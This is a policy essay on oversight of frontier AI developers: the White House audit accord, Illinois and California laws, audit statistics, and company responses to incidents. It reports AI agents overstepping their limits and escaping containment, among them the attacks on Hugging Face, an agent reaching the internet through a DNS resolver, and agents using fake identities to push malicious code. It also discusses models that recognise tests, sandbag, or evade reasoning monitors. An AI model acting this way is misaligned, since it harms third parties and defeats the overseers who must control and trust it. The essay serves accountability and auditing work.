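On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign this one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had circulated an early version of the commitment before the meeting, according to a Semafor report that Duball cites.

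Each company made four commitments:

- set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the authority to oversee this;
- have an outside auditor assess its work;
- have an independent committee of its board review the company's progress.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no penalties, and he praised the companies for policing themselves. The plan depends on auditors, but he told reporters it was hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models.

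The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Step each company should take | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
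| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last row has the softest wording, since the companies only "will aim to" have that committee meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in October that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

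The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. It covers models that a company is testing or using internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with such a model. Anyone can also check in January whether a company has named an auditor, while many of the 2023 promises were too vague to check. The accord also comes before any state requires such audits. Illinois is the only state with a law that will require them, starting in 2028.

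How much an auditor learns will depend on the access the company grants. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry into the attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Even if that is true, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an auditor.

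The promises could be more binding than the White House intended, because a company that publicly announces an outside audit and then arranges a meaningless one may have deceived the public. Bonta is making a similar argument about OpenAI's earlier assurances, and any state with a consumer protection law could try it. More specific commitments make such a case easier, which gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

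On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI countries, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, which had both joined Trump's accord.

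### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without a new law, as it did when it questioned OpenAI in 2023. At the end of September, news reports described an expanding FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. By early December, the agency seems to have announced no findings, settlement or lawsuit. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

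Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive bill, but it has not passed, according to Barmann. The bipartisan disclosure bill drafted by July has not become law either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that agreement was "elusive" and that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Trump still opposed federal legislation then, according to Duball.

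Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Critics object that the list of traits could cover models already in use, as the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) suggests. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but neither ban has passed.

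Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have failed so far. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade judges that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. That will often be difficult because there is no federal law on frontier AI.

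Bonta's decision to sue under general law also offers some protection here. Drafts of the 2025 ban made exceptions for certain laws that apply to all businesses, and a future ban on AI laws might not cover nuisance and unfair competition laws. Companies would then argue that a judge's order about how to test a model amounts to AI regulation.

### One national rule or many state ones

The best argument for a national rule is that the danger can cross state borders. An agent that escapes from a computer in California can attack a hospital in Ohio, whose voters had no part in writing California's law. Federal agencies know more than any state about cyberattacks and weapons, and much of what they know is classified. A national rule would also give developers one reporting deadline and one agency, instead of different ones in each state.

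Supporters of state action can point out that, while Congress failed to agree, states wrote the only American laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The public learned of the 80 losses of control because a state attorney general demanded answers and then sued. States can also improve on one another's laws, as Illinois did by adding yearly audits. Federal regulators may have better experts, but an administration that prefers voluntary promises may never ask them to enforce anything.

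There is a strong case for Congress to write a national rule, but it doesn't justify cancelling state laws first, because developers would then have no specific duties. The three state laws on frontier AI already let developers follow a comparable federal reporting rule instead. Once a federal rule was working, Congress could go further and override state reporting rules completely, while leaving states their power to sue over deception and injury. Companies would still face different juries in different states, as carmakers and drug companies do.

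## How outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, 2026 to 2028

Six developers have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few external assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised audit exists.

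Developers commonly make four claims about safety, and an auditor needs different evidence to check each one. A company can report a test result truthfully but ignore its own safety framework, or follow the framework and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous answers.

| Claim | What a checker needs | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A test gave a stated result | The same version of the model, the questions, the settings and the full records | The company tested a different version or published only its best result |
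| The company follows its safety framework | The exact text in force, records of decisions, interviews with staff | The text allows two readings, or employees hold back |
| A safeguard keeps harmful outputs below a stated rate | Many realistic trials and logs of real use | The trials are too few or too artificial, or the scoring misses failures |
| The company has reported all serious incidents | The right to search every system, and sources the company doesn't control | Nobody noticed the incident, or it happened on a system the checker never saw |

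### Whether a test gave the stated result

Test results are the easiest safety claims to check because another team can repeat the tests. That team needs the same version of the model, which can be hard to arrange when a company runs dozens of versions at once.

In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the update had been running on the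 new model all along. If she is right, Google's published evaluation results were genuine but described a different model. Outsiders can only infer which model the update used, but an auditor with Google's release records could check quickly.

A test result also depends on the testers' skill and effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes attempts to get past the software that blocks dangerous hacking requests. Testers working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, developed a method in about ten hours. The two exercises differed, but OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled groups succeeded faster. A report that testers found no way through therefore means little unless the company says who the testers were and how long they had.

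Public access to a model is usually too limited for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. Safety filters can hide the model's abilities, and query limits can leave testers with too few results to draw conclusions, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). To measure the model's full abilities, testers need a version without the filters, which only the developer can supply.

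### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The model in that system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project alleged that, under the framework, this rating also required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment here means a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Under SB 53, breaching the framework would also break the law.

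OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model had high hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

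To decide who was right, an auditor would have to determine whether the High rating alone triggered the duty. If it did, OpenAI probably broke its framework, because it concedes in the system card that its monitoring of the model's internal use checked activity only after the fact and was not adequate for the safeguards report that such a risk would require. If the duty also required long-range autonomy, the auditor would need to know whether the model had it. Nobody could answer that, because OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

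OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High, but applied that rating because it could not rule it out. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. An auditor could reasonably ask why OpenAI did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. They have a good case, since OpenAI admitted that the text could give the impression the Midas Project took from it. But no independent body existed to rule on the dispute before or after the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding seems to have followed. SB 53's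 exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but a court would still have to interpret the framework to decide whether the company had complied.

The disputed safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether the company had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

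Precisely worded commitments are easier to check, though companies can still dispute when they apply. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An auditor could at least have reported that the model exceeded the limit and let readers judge xAI's reason for exempting it.

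### Frameworks that change without notice

An auditor judging compliance has to know which commitments were in force on a given day. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. In 64% of cases where a commitment changed materially, the developer did not disclose, in its own account of the revision, both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosure. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments (70% undisclosed on the stricter standard) than about strengthening them (52%).

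An AI model did most of the first coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The gap between the strict and lenient figures also shows how much they depend on what counts as telling the reader. Zhu's finding that developers had replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label does not depend on that judgment. Because of these replacements, two people who had each downloaded "the framework" could have had different documents.

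SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change but not to list what changed. Zhu would require a list. This seems an easy fix, because any company can produce a marked-up copy, and Anthropic already does for its main safety policy.

Even a stable and precise safety framework cannot show whether a company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, acknowledges this limit. Auditors need to see who approved a release, what evidence those people had, and whether anyone objected. They also need employees to talk to them. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or hold shares that would lose value. Lawyers also make checking harder, because a written finding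 that the company knew of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions about mixing drugs. A tester asks 1,000 such questions and gets no dangerous answers. This result does not confirm the claim, because a chatbot that gave dangerous answers to 1 in 500 questions would still pass the test about 14% of the time.

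If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

A tester who runs 1,000 trials without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To conclude that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

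| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Dangerous answers still possible in 100 million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

Software can easily run 30,000 trials, but making them independent, as the formula assumes, is harder. Rewording 300 questions 100 times each does not produce 30,000 independent trials. If rewording doesn't affect whether the chatbot fails, they count as only 300, and the tester has ruled out only failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher.

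The trials must also resemble real use for the failure rate to apply outside the test. OpenAI warns that error rates on its standard safety tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built those tests from cases its models handled badly. These tests probably overstate the everyday failure rate. Tests made of single questions can understate it, since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations, like those Adam Raine had with ChatGPT. To measure the rate accurately, a tester has to match the length, language and subject of real conversations, which only the company knows.

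Deliberate misuse needs a separate calculation because attackers can keep trying. AISI's method for getting past the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt would produce that result. A company could then truthfully say that its safeguard stopped more than 99% of attempts, even though an attacker willing to make 200 attempts would usually succeed.

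Testers also have to recognise the failures. Paying people to read 30,000 answers would be expensive, so testers use software to score them. On a set of hard examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 88.8% of the answers that human experts had labelled as risky. If a scorer with that success rate found no failures in 30,000 trials, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8,900. About three-quarters of the answers the monitor flagged were false alarms, so people would still have to check the flagged answers.

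### Why very rare harms need the company's logs

An auditor can look for very rare failures that have already happened by searching records of a chatbot's real conversations, if the developer has kept them. Nobody will run the 300 million realistic trials needed to test for a harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations, but a large chatbot has that many conversations in ordinary use.

Even then, reading a random sample isn't enough. A chatbot might have 100 million conversations about drugs in a year, of which the company's software flags 50,000 as dangerous. If the auditor reads 30,000 of the rest, chosen at random, and finds no dangerous ones, the same formula shows that the software could still have missed nearly 10,000.

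The auditor can do better by looking where failures are most likely, for example among conversations that the software scored just below its threshold. If there are a million of those, a sample of 30,000 with no missed cases limits the total in that group to about 100. The auditor still has to assume that the other 99 million are safer, and can test this assumption with complaints, hospital reports and lawsuits. If families keep bringing cases from conversations that scored near zero, the software is failing to detect a kind of danger, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

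Logs contain people's private conversations, so giving outsiders access to them can compromise privacy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that AI be used to summarise material too sensitive to share. Anthropic and AISI have tried technology that lets each side keep its confidential information from the other during a test, but only on small systems that the public does not use.

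### Whether the company has reported everything

A developer's claim that it has reported all serious incidents is the hardest to check, because the evidence against it would be the incidents the developer left out. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, but outsiders couldn't tell from that number whether it covered all of them or a small fraction.

An auditor can roughly estimate the total number of incidents by searching the company's logs separately. Suppose the company lists 40 incidents. The auditor searches the logs without looking at the list and finds 20, of which 10 are on it. The company seems to have caught about half of the incidents, so the true total is around 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the two searches are statistically independent, but they rarely are, because both tend to find the obvious incidents and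 miss the subtle ones. The true total is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

Auditors also need to know that the logs are complete. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company used with the training runs and tests it reports. A large unexplained gap could mean the company has a system it hasn't shown the auditors. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers and having auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

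These checks cannot find an incident that left no record. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so it produced no records for an auditor to sample. When checking this claim, an auditor may learn more from the state of a company's monitoring than from the length of its incident list.

### Four levels of assurance

Companies already hire outsiders for some testing, but readers of the results often can't tell how deep the testing went. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. They also give their own loose estimates of the costs.

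| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, systems nobody mentioned |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
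| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Level 1 is enough to check many test results. Checking compliance with a framework requires at least level 2, since the auditor has to compare what the company wrote with what its staff did. Checking a claim that every incident has been reported requires level 3, because auditors at level 2 assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

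The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. It describes level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible. Cost is a weak excuse for stopping at level 1. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, though the audit would also take staff time and create a risk of leaks. METR's inquiry at OpenAI in the summer does not fit neatly into any of the levels, because METR had deep access to the agents' records but no mandate to assess the company's safeguards.

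Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if audits became normal. The paper's table is still useful to sceptics because it shows what each kind of audit would miss.

### Illinois's audit rule

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

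The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting technical experts in frontier safety. Legislators tightened this requirement in May. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI. The final wording would let an accounting firm qualify by bringing in specialists, which is probably sensible. *Third-party compliance reviews* rates the four largest accounting firms high on managing risk and low on knowledge of frontier AI. It rates firms that test AI models high on knowledge of AI and medium on managing risk.

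Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The rule has no provision on consulting work or on how often a developer must change auditors, so an auditor could still hope for more business from a satisfied client.

The version that the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The text does not expressly mention access to the models or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that these are also necessary, but a company could cite their omission to argue that the audit should be limited to documents.

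In the Senate's text, auditors check compliance only with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes the audit as covering the framework requirements, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as covering the Act's obligations generally. On the narrower reading, an auditor would check whether a company had a procedure for identifying incidents, but not whether it had reported them all. This would be odd, because Illinois will accept a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting.

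Auditors must say whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit faces the Act's ordinary penalties.

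In July 2025, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 53, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

| | Illinois, SB 315 | Audit clause dropped from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2028 | 2030 |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with the law, and are its internal controls good? | Has the developer followed its safety plan, and is the plan clear enough to judge? |
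| What the state receives | A redacted report | A high-level summary |
| What the public sees | A summary and the redacted report | The summary, within the attorney general's yearly report |
| Penalties for auditors | None in the audit provisions | Civil penalties |

Illinois's rule handles publication better than California's dropped clause and starts two years sooner. The California committee reasonably wanted to give a young industry time to grow, but a deadline also gives firms a reason to enter the market. The California clause handled vague promises better. It would have let an auditor report that OpenAI's framework was too unclear to support a conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex, without choosing between the two readings. An Illinois auditor could perhaps make the same criticism when assessing internal controls, but the law doesn't require it.

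TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective" decisions about safety. The objection is partly right, largely because developers' safety frameworks are vague. Developers can make audits less subjective by writing promises that auditors can test.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois and under the White House accord, the developer picks its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries have repeatedly had this problem, and they want research on ways to pay auditors without involving the companies. At their third level, auditors' pay would have to come from a source other than the developer.

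Because there are so few developers, auditors can hardly avoid depending on individual clients for much of their income. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat. If a specialist firm audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees and did nothing else, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

Auditors also lack an agreed standard to audit against. Illinois refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues say no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. A group of testing organisations has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers issues such as access and conflicts of interest. Gallagher argues that an audit proves little if the company wrote itself an easy framework. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules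 under a federal regulator's supervision. A similar board for AI would need members who understand the technology but do not work for the six or so companies that know it best, and few such people exist.

Some prominent calls for rules come from people who sell audits. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai complains that the White House accord does not say who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that provides such assessments. Days later, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

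Both firms could gain from rules that favour established auditors over newcomers and nonprofits, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. The accord plainly leaves these matters open, and a developer could satisfy it by hiring the firm that helped design its controls. Legislators should probably accept the complaint but be more careful about the remedy, particularly if it involves accreditation that only large firms can afford.

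### Government testers and models that notice tests

Having governments do the testing would remove the commercial conflict, but government testers make mistakes too. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. The agents had open access to the internet and some safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Pinsent Masons, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set some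 tasks up wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to tell the models to leave real people alone. AISI knew of no real-world harm and disclosed the incident within about ten days, faster and more fully than most companies have. But it was investigating itself, both in that first report and in October, when it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. A state that runs dangerous tests needs containment rules and outside inspection for its own testers too.

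Whoever runs a test, the model may also recognise it and behave better as a result. A newer model that does well may be safer than an older one, or only better at recognising tests.

Models' ability to recognise tests affects every claim that depends on testing, and it can invalidate failure rates calculated from clean trials. Suppose a model recognises 99% of 30,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves with real users, so the tester has ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. In practice, the tester does not know what share of the trials the model recognised. Models sometimes mention their suspicions in their written reasoning, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

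Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations. With deeper access, they can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test or is deliberately doing badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as recorded in the developer's logs. If a model refuses dangerous requests far more often in tests than in ordinary use, its test scores overstate its safety. An auditor can establish this without knowing why the behaviour differs, but only if the developer provides the logs.

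## What developers changed under pressure and what they withdrew, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can see little of what happens inside a developer, but they can see some changes to its products and rules. OpenAI and Character.AI made the changes below after deaths, lawsuits or the attack on Hugging Face, though no court had ordered them to.

| Date | Change | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines sue, and parents testify in the Senate |
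| 25 November 2025 | Deadline for Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s | Lawsuits, questions from the FTC and a Senate bill |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents attack Hugging Face |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sues in June |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | Another agent gets online |
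| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI says it will end internet access during frontier training | Eight more states sue |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI describes new ways to contain and halt its models | California sues |

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, and introduced them about five weeks later. Pressure best explains the timing, since teenagers had used ChatGPT for almost three years without such controls.

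The teenagers' version goes further, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users get it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

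The lawsuits are only one possible reason for this version. Some of its features, such as reminders to take a break, resemble what California's SB 243 has required of companion chatbots since January 2026. Companies also had a commercial reason to separate teenagers from adults. *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots* describes chatbot companies making conversations tamer for younger users while letting adults have erotic ones.

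OpenAI gave no figures comparing harm to teenagers before and after these changes. It has added tests for under-18s to its system cards, but they measure how a model answers difficult questions, not how often teenagers get hurt. Common Sense Media found in October that some of the protections did not work as intended.

Character.AI made a more drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it said it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and would limit their time until the ban took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. The company is very unlikely to have planned the change in a day, so the lawsuits and the FTC's September questions probably influenced it more than the bill did.

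Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages. The Kentucky Attorney General later complained that minors could still use other features, including one that let them set up explicit and romantic stories between characters. No one seems to have published a comparison of reports of harm before and after the deadline. Even a fall in reports about Character.AI would not prove that teenagers were safer, because they could have moved to another chatbot.

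Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. CBS News reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed high costs alongside possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at over $50 million and emphasises the cost of development. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company's costs were so high that it might have failed without them.

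### OpenAI stops training twice

In late July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It didn't announce the pause until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point.

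OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, so the company may have been following its own rules when it later restricted Astra. Those rules are a weaker explanation for the pause, which began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August.

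OpenAI's earlier conduct suggests that publicity mattered. When agents crashed an internal server at the start of July, the company made repairs and resumed testing within days. It stopped for two weeks only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. But that attack was much more serious than the server crash, and agents had also taken over some of OpenAI's own research systems, so the company had good reason to stop even without publicity.

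OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. Part of the monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect the model's real aims, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes.

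On 20 September an OpenAI agent that had no permission to use the internet got online during a search task. It discovered that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI paused training again, although sending questions to a chatbot is far less serious than attacking another company, so it had evidently become less tolerant of escapes. California's attorney general was also investigating OpenAI that month, and members of Congress wanted AI companies to have "kill switches".

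OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

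OpenAI next ended internet access during frontier training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November it added that software automatically halts a training job when it detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research models stop producing output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds is not directly comparable with September's two and a half hours because it excludes the time needed to notice a problem. The automatic halt could save more time if the software recognises routes to the internet as unusual as a DNS resolver.

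Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether escapes have become rarer. The company has disclosed dozens of incidents, including six in one announcement on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), but it has not published a rate, such as incidents per thousand tests. Its list may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

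### Promises to pause become weaker

Developers used to promise in their safety frameworks that they would stop developing a model if it gained a dangerous ability before the right safeguards were ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently.

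A serious argument for such conditions is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. The institute found that recent calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for a joint pause did not define what would trigger or end one, or who would decide.

Within weeks of the index, OpenAI paused alone. That shows a company can stop without waiting for its competitors, at least briefly. But the pause lasted two weeks, a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one, and OpenAI chose when to end it.

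The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies. The experts used evidence available by 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert gave a letter grade in each area they reviewed and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

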